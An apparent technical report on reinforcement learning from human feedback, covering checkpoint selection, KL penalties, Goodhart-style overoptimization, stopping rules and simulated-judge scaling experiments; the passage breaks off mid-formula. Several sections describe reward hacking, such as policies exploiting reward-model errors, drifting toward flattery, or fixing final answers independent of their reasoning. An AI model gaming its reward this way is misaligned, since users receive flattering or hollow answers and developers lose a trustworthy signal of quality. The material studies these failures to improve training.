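# Choosing among RLHF checkpoints and deciding when to stop optimizing

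## From one training run to many candidate models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. Developers use it, or a method derived from it, to turn a network that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions. During training, they save copies of the model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints (or "snapshots" in many papers). No two checkpoints behave quite alike. A later one may be more helpful, or wordier, or quicker to refuse. Developers normally release one to the public, so they have to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to choose. Those decisions can settle aspects of the model's behavior that the training data left open.

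### The training pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining), answers in two sentences and stops.

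Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and many later pipelines are variations on OpenAI's. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

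From those comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $r_\theta$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is near zero when the preferred answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. Only the gap counts; adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The gap also works as a forecast. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic study, put the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at $1/(1+e^{r(B)-r(A)})$.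 A lead of one point therefore means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

The score reflects the preferences of a fairly small group of people who often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of them predicted those of the remaining fifth with roughly 70% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of particular people, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

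In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads along. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

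Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model from which feedback training starts. The formula has the same form as the reward model's loss, but with a log-ratio of the two models' probabilities in place of the score. This substitution works because the penalized objective described below has a known exact solution.

Comparisons can also come from a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model judge harm. They wrote 16 principles in plain English. A helpful but unguarded model first criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers using principles drawn at random, and the team fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. A feedback model then received pairs of answers, each pair with one principle, and chose between them in a multiple-choice format. Its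 probabilities for the two options became the label. The team mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train one reward model, and the rest of the pipeline was ordinary RLHF.

Some pipelines have since come to rely even less on human labelers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes building preference pairs for its reasoning models without a judge. A model with 32 billion parameters generates the "preferred" answer and one with 0.6 billion generates the "rejected" answer, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. Reinforcement learning follows, in which programs check mathematics, code and adherence to instructions, while a language model grades open-ended chat.

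### KL divergence and overoptimization

A reward model is trustworthy only on text resembling the text it learned from. Under enough pressure the model in training finds answers that score well and read badly, which is the reason *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives for adding a brake. The brake is a penalty on distance from the reference policy, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

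The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

To estimate the divergence, we draw many answers from the trained model, compute how many times more probable each one is under that model than under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the reference policy split evenly between a polite answer and a curt one, and the trained model is polite nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference policy gave once in a thousand tries, it is 6.9 nats.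 The penalty is therefore largest for answers the reference policy would hardly ever have written, whether or not they are bad. A shift toward flattery adds little to the penalty if the reference policy already flattered now and then.

The weight β sets how much reward is deducted per nat of KL divergence, and teams handle it quite differently. In the 2022 assistant study, Bai and colleagues used 0.001. Since the divergence mostly stayed below 100 nats, the penalty came to less than a tenth of a reward point, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to about 52%, and they suspected it was unnecessary. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's models, lists a β of 0.05 for the 7-billion-parameter model and values between 0.03 and 0.1 for successive runs of the 13-billion-parameter one. The *Olmo 3* team removed the term from its reinforcement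 learning entirely and reports that this did not lead to overoptimization. Reward scales differ between these projects, so comparing the values directly would be misleading. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still had a KL penalty in 2026.

Overoptimization is continued training that raises the score while the quality it is meant to measure falls. If a call center pays its staff by calls closed per hour, they at first waste less time but later hang up on difficult customers, and the count keeps rising. In chat models, the symptoms include padding, stock phrases and hedging. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course based on the textbook, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized model scores better even on new prompts. Because the measure itself is flawed, scoring more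 prompts with the same reward model will not reveal the problem.

One remedy is early stopping, which means ending a run or going back to an earlier checkpoint because a measure not used in training has stopped improving. This requires someone to choose a second measure.

### Where the candidates come from

A single training run can produce many candidate models. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports saving a checkpoint every 200 steps. Repeated rounds of training add more candidates. Anthropic retrained its 2022 assistant and the reward models for it roughly every week on fresh comparisons. Testing different settings adds still more. With a new base model, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) over a wide range, trying again within the best part of that range, and repeating the best few settings with different random seeds, because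 luck has a real effect on the finished model. Working out a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the final few runs.

*Olmo 3* shows how quickly candidates multiply. At the SFT stage, the team swept learning rates and, for its reasoning model, kept a weighted merge of two checkpoints trained with different settings. At the DPO stage, it varied the learning rate and the amount of data. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant meant for everyday chat, it also compared nine hand-made prompt mixes and several limits on answer length. It then carried two DPO models into reinforcement learning and chose among the resulting checkpoints. A candidate for release can therefore be one checkpoint or a merge of several. Most candidates are set aside. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) draws on 16 models from the development of a single 104-billion-parameter system, each from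 a separate run, half from SFT and half from preference training.

### When to stop, and what to release

A team decides when to stop a run while it is in progress, then chooses which model to release from candidates that may come from many runs. It can get one of these decisions right and the other wrong, though people tend to describe both as picking the best checkpoint. A team may stop every run at a sensible point and still release the wrong candidate, or let a run go too long and recover by going back to a checkpoint from a few thousand steps earlier.

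When to end a training run depends heavily on how the model is measured. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the data. The models began to overfit after the first pass, judging by the usual test, prediction loss on held-out examples. By that measure, training should have stopped there. But further passes improved both the reward model's score and human ratings, so the team selected models by reward score.

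*Olmo 3* reports a case in which no single stopping point was best for every skill. Scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, and on a set of logic puzzles rose until DPO had used about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then leveled off or fell. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was still climbing when the other two began to drop. Choosing the amount of data therefore means deciding how much conversation matters relative to competition mathematics. Some runs also end for reasons unrelated to quality. The team released its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and later continued the same run to 2,300 steps. It stopped there because it lacked the computing power to go on, although scores had not yet leveled off.

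The Olmo 3 Instruct team first ranked checkpoints by average benchmark score, breaking ties by giving more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers bring no advantage. Staff then tried the models in conversation, which developers call a "vibe test". Limiting answer length at the DPO stage had lowered math scores, but the testers almost always preferred the shorter, more direct model, and the team knowingly put usability first. The shorter model also did better after reinforcement learning, though nobody could have counted on that beforehand. The team's choice was a judgment about how an assistant should talk, and outsiders know about it because the team documented it.

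### What people still decide when an AI does the labeling

AI feedback takes people out of the most laborious step, the comparing of answers. At least five decisions stay with them.

1. Writing the principles. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and rewrote some of them after over-trained models became preachy. They also found that a feedback model that reasoned aloud was too sure of itself, and forced its probabilities into a band from 40% to 60%. A band from 20% to 80% had helped less.
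2. Setting β, or dropping the penalty, which fixes how cheaply the model can leave the reference policy behind.
3. Choosing the stopping measure. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* the judge was itself an AI, Claude 2, which compared each checkpoint's answers with those of the one before on 253 validation examples. The researchers picked the judge, the examples and the interval.
4. Reading transcripts. The Olmo 3 team tried two limits on response length in reinforcement learning and saw little difference in benchmark scores; the undesirable behavior of some versions came to light only when people used them in an internal demo.
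5. Approving the release, a step at which OpenAI let through the GPT-4o update of April 2025 although, as Lambert recounts, expert testers had said it "felt off".

An AI agent can even choose among the candidates. In one trial in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a 25/75 merge of two models that solved 12 of 50 validation tasks. It also tried an average of three checkpoints, which solved 10, and a 30/70 merge, which solved 5, and it kept the 25/75 merge. The agent judged the candidates by the number of tasks solved, which does not measure a model's manner or restraint.

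Deciding when to stop training and which candidate to choose can involve judgments about acceptable behavior, some more visible than others. A written principle against preachiness is plainly a view about manners. A value of β or a benchmark average looks purely technical, yet either could decide whether users get the flattering candidate or the blunt one. It is also possible that the candidates from a well-run pipeline differ so little that the choice hardly matters, and only evidence about actual checkpoints can rule that out.

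Several kinds of evidence are available, each with a different weakness. Mathematics can establish what a KL penalty does to an ideal model under a given reward, but not whether the reward is any good. Experiments with a simulated judge can track "true" quality along a whole run, but only because the true judge is another model. Studies with human raters come closer to what matters, though they cover a few dozen checkpoints at most and the ratings depend on the instructions raters are given. Statistics can show how often the luckiest candidate gets the top score, but not which behavior deserved to win. Developers' reports and system cards (published accounts of how a developer tested a model) describe real decisions, but the developer chooses what to mention. Results from a simulated judge therefore need to be checked against human ratings, and a developer's account of its own choice needs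 to be checked against both.

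## What theory says a KL penalty and a stopping point do

Developers can partly predict what a KL penalty will do before training, whereas they learn what most post-training choices do only by trying them. Once a team has fixed the reward model, the reference policy and the penalty coefficient β, a short calculation gives the policy that training would reach if it optimized the objective perfectly. A real run only approximates that policy, but the calculation shows which behavior the settings favor.

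### The exact solution

Let $J(\pi)$ stand for the objective from the previous section, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Exactly one policy maximizes it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. It then divides by $Z$, the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

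*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting that expression in place of the reward in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies are identical, so $J$ is highest at $\pi = \pi^*$. DPO uses the same algebra. When we subtract one answer's reward from another's for the same prompt, $\log Z$ cancels, leaving the difference in log-ratios that appears in the DPO loss.

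*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution as an update of beliefs: the reference policy is the starting belief, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much weight the evidence gets. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. The paper calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even with a flawless reward model. With a very large β, the model stays at the reference policy. Between these extremes, an answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that an answer it does give always keeps some probability. A KL penalty can therefore make answers that the reference policy rarely gives less likely, but it cannot rule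 them out.

### A worked example

Suppose a user shows an assistant a mediocre business plan. The reference policy gives an honest assessment with probability 0.60, gives a flattering one with probability 0.39, and calls the user a genius with probability 0.01. The reward model, which learned from raters who enjoyed praise, scores these answers 0, 1 and 4, respectively.

At β = 1 the products are 0.60 × e⁰ = 0.60 for honesty, 0.39 × e¹ = 1.06 for flattery and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55 for extreme flattery. Their sum is $Z$ = 2.21, so the probability of extreme flattery is 0.55/2.21, or about 25%. The KL divergence equals the average reward divided by β, minus $\log Z$, which here is 1.47 − 0.79 = 0.68 nats. The same steps give the other rows.

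| Setting | Honest | Flattering | Extreme flattery | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.43 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 45.6% | 48.8% | 5.6% | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 27.2% | 48.1% | 24.7% | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 89.5% | 3.67 | 3.83 |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. The change is also abrupt. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that two answers become equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. In this example, flattery becomes more likely than honesty once β falls below about 2.3, and extreme flattery becomes more likely than ordinary flattery below about 0.8.

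A developer can also set a budget, maximizing reward while keeping the KL divergence under some number of nats, which is the same constraint in another form. A budget of 0.68 nats leads to the same policy as β = 1, and a budget of 3.83 nats to the same policy as β = 0.5. In each case, β is the penalty per nat at which the model uses exactly its budget. The two forms behave differently when the reward model changes. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a team that keeps β fixed and adopts a reward model with a wider scale loosens the constraint, perhaps without noticing. A fixed budget prevents that. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that teams often adjust β during a run to hold the divergence near a target, which is close to fixing a budget.

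### Where judgment enters

Raters' judgments affect the ideal policy through the rewards. Developers choose the reference policy and β. Because a real run has to end, they also choose the measure used to decide when to stop. Arguably, each of these choices encodes a view about acceptable behavior.

The final policy also depends on the reference policy. Suppose better SFT data had cut the extreme answer from 1% to 0.1% before feedback training began, with the honest answer making up the difference. At β = 1 the extreme answer would then end at 3% instead of 25%. To get the same result by changing the reward model, the team would have to lower that answer's score by 2.3 points. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio at every β, so the reference policy alone determines that ratio. For example, if the raters never cared whether an assistant says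 "I might be wrong", the people who wrote the SFT answers determined how often it does.

β sets how strong a preference must be before unusual behavior becomes common. In the words of Korbak and colleagues, it determines "how much reward is needed to justify departing" from the starting model. Converting score gaps into predicted preferences makes this concrete. For the extreme answer to become as likely as the honest one, its reward must be higher by β times the logarithm of 60, the ratio of their starting probabilities. At β = 0.5 that takes a lead of two points, which corresponds to judges preferring it about 89% of the time. At β = 2 it takes a lead of eight points, or more than 99.9%. Choosing β is thus a little like choosing a standard of proof.

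The best checkpoint in a run depends on the measure used to choose it. Suppose training moves the model down the table from the reference policy toward β = 0.5. The reward score keeps rising, which favors continuing, while the share of honest answers keeps falling, which favors the reference policy. A third measure could be users' opinion of the advice a month later. If they rate honesty 0, flattery 1 and extreme flattery −2, the average rises from 0.37 to a peak of 0.40 when β is a little above 3, then falls to −1.7 by β = 0.5. InstructGPT's training involved such a conflict between prediction loss and human ratings.

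The argument is most convincing for the reference policy and the stopping measure. There are two objections to applying it to β, one about what KL divergence measures and one about why engineers set β as they do.

### What the KL divergence misses

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of a policy's answers have changed from the reference policy's, regardless of what the answers say. If an assistant used to open half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Of course", and now always opens with "Sure", that change adds 0.69 nats. This is slightly more than the change at β = 1 in the table, where a quarter of the answers became extreme flattery. Rare harms add even less. Raising the frequency of some dangerous answer from one in 10,000 to one in 100 adds only about 0.04 nats, but with ten million conversations a day, it means 100,000 dangerous answers instead of 1,000. Gao, Schulman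 and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note more generally that some changes increase the divergence without affecting reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers to a problem, and describes a case in which the KL penalty steers the model toward changing only its final answer. Most implementations sum the penalty over tokens (words or parts of words). A model that changes its whole chain of reasoning incurs a penalty at every step, whereas one that leaves the reasoning alone and always writes the same final answer incurs it only on the last few tokens and still gets the full reward. The divergence stays small even though the answers no longer depend on the reasoning.

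Small changes also add up when a model acts repeatedly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a controller that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that favored saving money on insulin. A policy that gave patients slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original in its individual actions, but their glucose went far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the situations patients ended up in improved on the original policy, while penalizing differences between actions did not. The two penalties are equivalent for single chat answers, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

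They recommend another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, which rises much more steeply as answers become rarer under the reference policy. In the worked example, the KL divergence grows about 47-fold between β = 2 and β = 0.5, and the chi-squared divergence about 290-fold. Chi-squared also separates the two changes that KL rates about equally, giving 1 for always saying "Sure" and 5.8 for extreme flattery in a quarter of answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization when the preference data cover only some of the possible answers. They replace it with a mix of chi-squared and KL, which takes a one-line change to DPO. Under their assumptions, the amount of data needed to match a given policy then depends on how well the data cover that policy, rather than every policy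 the model might drift into. Chi-squared still measures how rare an answer is rather than how harmful it is, so if the reference policy seldom admits a mistake, learning to admit mistakes will be penalized heavily too.

β sets how strongly training penalizes answers that are unusual for the reference policy, whether or not they are flattering. Its effect on flattery therefore depends on the reference policy and the reward model.

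### Settings chosen for stability, and runs without a penalty

Engineers often choose β to keep a run from breaking down, with no particular behavior in mind. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this description. It argues that maximizing expected reward pushes a model toward a single outcome and that the KL penalty only resists this push, so teams have to tune the penalty carefully to avoid degenerate output. If an engineer picked β because lower values produced gibberish, we can infer little from it about their views on flattery, but it still affects how much flattery users get.

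Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the penalty can also be read as reflecting how much one trusts the reward model. For their chi-squared version, they derive a strength equal to the standard deviation of the proxy reward times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward on answers from the reference policy. This factor falls from 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. The rule is a principled way to set the penalty, but to estimate $\rho$ somebody has to judge the true reward for at least a sample of answers. Laidlaw and colleagues have no comparable rule for KL, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on such settings.

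In theory from 2025 and 2026, β looks less important than it does in the worked example. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely under the ideal policy as another that had the same probability under the starting model. The ideal policy therefore hardly varies its answers, so the researchers attribute the loss of variety after reinforcement learning to the objective rather than to a flaw in the algorithm. They propose adjusting the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers end up equally likely. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a strong enough KL penalty does preserve some variety, but the benefit depends on starting from a capable model, because staying close to a weak one hinders learning.

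Some teams, including the Olmo 3 team, have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale projects that trained reasoning models successfully without one. It adds that the penalty never fixed the underlying problem, because a model that maximizes a faulty reward within a small distance of the reference policy is still maximizing a faulty reward. Since both projects involved reasoning tasks, and one used fixed rules to compute the reward, they are weaker evidence for dropping the penalty when a reward model scores manners.

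Even a published β may not describe the constraint a model trained under. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that several common ways of coding the penalty do not, on average, push the model in the intended direction. The constraint also depends on the number of training rounds if a team makes each newly trained model the reference policy for the next round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds at a given β lead in theory to the same policy as one round at β/$k$. In the worked example, two rounds at β = 1 bring extreme flattery to 90%, although each round looks moderate on its own. The paper's experiments match the prediction for the proxy reward, but true reward was significantly higher with resetting the reference policy than with a lower β. True reward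 therefore also depends on how training reaches the final policy, which the exact solution does not describe.

With a weak penalty or none, more depends on when training ends. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold, and Gao and colleagues found that in their setup a penalty affected true quality much as early stopping did. If a developer sets β to zero, whoever ends the run therefore still has to judge how far the model may move.

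### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

None of this yet explains why quality should fall as the score rises. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and its mildest version, regressional Goodhart, comes from plain noise. Suppose the proxy reward $\hat{X}$ equals the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward $\hat{x}$ as

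$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If both averages are zero and the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 4. High scores overstate an answer's value because they partly reflect noise, just as the top score on an exam can reflect luck as well as ability. But the fraction is always positive, so with this kind of noise a higher score still means a better answer on average, and optimizing for the score is never harmful, though it gains less than the scores suggest.

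Gao and colleagues did see quality fall, so something else must have caused the drop. They attribute it mainly to how the reward model behaves on unfamiliar text. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length far past the point where length helps.

Kwa and colleagues examine a different case, in which the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example. They prove that if the reward has such a tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

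For example, suppose the reference policy has a $1/t^2$ chance of producing an answer that scores above $t$. A second policy matches it except that it gives such answers with probability $10/t$, which raises the average score by more than ten points. For $t$ = 1,000, it gives them 1% of the time, at a divergence of about 0.08 nats. For $t$ = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, at a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The policy therefore has to change less when it exploits bigger errors. If the tail were exponential, the same shift at $t$ = 1,000 would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

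If true quality has no such tail, a policy this close to the reference policy can hardly be better than it. The score has risen sharply, but nearly every answer is one users would have received anyway. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the name suggests something worse than training that achieves nothing. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage, and prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error.

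The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how a run unfolds. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and found scores that mostly looked close to normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense found no stronger evidence of heavy tails. A chat model that gave the best text from that search 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 reward points for 13.35 nats of KL divergence. A stronger search might find a worse case, and a bounded reward would rule the problem out.

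If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, theory says the ideal policy's quality rises without limit as β falls toward zero. But the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed and overoptimization still happens, so they suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, a reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors, zero on average, on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers with lucky errors, and heavy selection brings quality back to where it began. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and reaches a compatible result. In one of its examples, quality sinks toward zero, and sinks faster when the error has a lighter tail, because of how error and quality are linked. They are also linked in the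 business-plan example, where the answer the reward model overrates most is the one users come to regret.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a class of simple decision problems, there is a rule for stopping training before quality falls. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so that every policy is a point in a many-sided solid and every reward function is a direction. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward until it hits a face of the solid, then moves it along that face. If the proxy and true rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch improves both. After a turn, the path may lead away from the true reward and lower quality.

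The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Each time the optimization path turns, it deviates more from the proxy's direction, so each unit of movement increases the proxy reward by less. Training should stop once that gain drops below sin θ times its largest possible value, because going further would lower at least one reward that could be the true one, given θ. If θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until the gain falls to 17% of the maximum, but if θ is 30 degrees, it has to stop at 50%.

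Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, randomly generated problems with up to 512 states, and similar small environments. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

A rule this cautious can stop too early, and the measured losses support that concern, although they were smaller when θ was small. The rule does not, however, try to protect every conceivable goal, which would make it useless. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for getting closer to a customer's door, with a pond on the way. At first, heading for the door also raises the chance of falling into the pond, so a "true" reward for falling in would rise along with the proxy, then drop as soon as the robot learned to go around. A rule that protected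 even that goal would have to stop the robot at the water's edge. This rule avoids the problem because θ excludes goals so far from the proxy, and because the angle compares rewards over everything a policy goes on to do, not over its first few steps. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in quality is essential.

Finding θ is the harder problem for a language model. Setting this limit on the angle too high only makes the rule stop sooner than necessary, but setting it too low removes the guarantee, and the result can be as bad as training with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues propose estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. For a chat assistant, using expert judgments means deciding which experts to ask, and people often disagree about which answer is better.

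## Where true quality peaks in experiments with a simulated judge

Finding the point where quality starts to fall would ideally involve measuring true quality throughout a run. Human raters would have to make a very large number of comparisons, because neighboring checkpoints differ so little. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of the raters. They treated the score from the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT as true quality, or gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, much as reward models are usually trained on people's choices, and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy reward. This let them plot both scores at any point in a run.

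### How quality rises and falls

The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT. It generated pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold-model score always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team held back 10% to test the proxies. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team also rescaled the gold reward so that the starting policy averaged zero and one unit equaled one standard deviation.

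The experiments optimized against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. In best-of-n, the policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

Under both methods the gold reward rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fit the gold curves:

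$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast that improvement wears off. (The paper calls them α and β, but this report uses β for the strength of the KL penalty.) The square root is convenient because, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

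Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$. In an invented example, best-of-n with $a$ = 0.8 and $b$ = 0.15 peaks at $d$ = 2.67, or about 7.1 nats, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 3,300 answers. Reinforcement learning with $a$ = 0.8 and $b$ = 0.3 peaks at $d$ = 5.29, or about 28 nats.

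The formulas also show how much a badly timed stop would cost. The share of the peak gain that remains depends only on how far the run stops from the peak, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$:

| KL divergence at the stopping point | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak value | 75% | 85% |
| Half the peak value | 91% | 95% |
| The peak value | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the peak value | 83% | 92% |
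| Four times the peak value | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early loses less gold reward than stopping too late by the same factor. Both losses are small near the peak, so a wide range of checkpoints have nearly the same gold reward.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several against their data, which makes a good fit less impressive. For best-of-n, however, they chose the formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then tested it up to $n$ = 60,000, and it still held. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the starting point, so it is probably wrong for very short runs.

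Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and so a later peak. In reinforcement learning, the team could use one value of $a$ for every proxy size and vary only $b$. The peak is sensitive to $b$ because of the exponential. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 28 nats to 81. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, even large reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team compared only these two policy sizes.

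Later work supports the general shape. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the main trends with open models and a different gold model. For best-of-n they used proxies trained on partly wrong labels, since they had trouble producing a decline otherwise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and arrived at a different formula, in which performance grows roughly with

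$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

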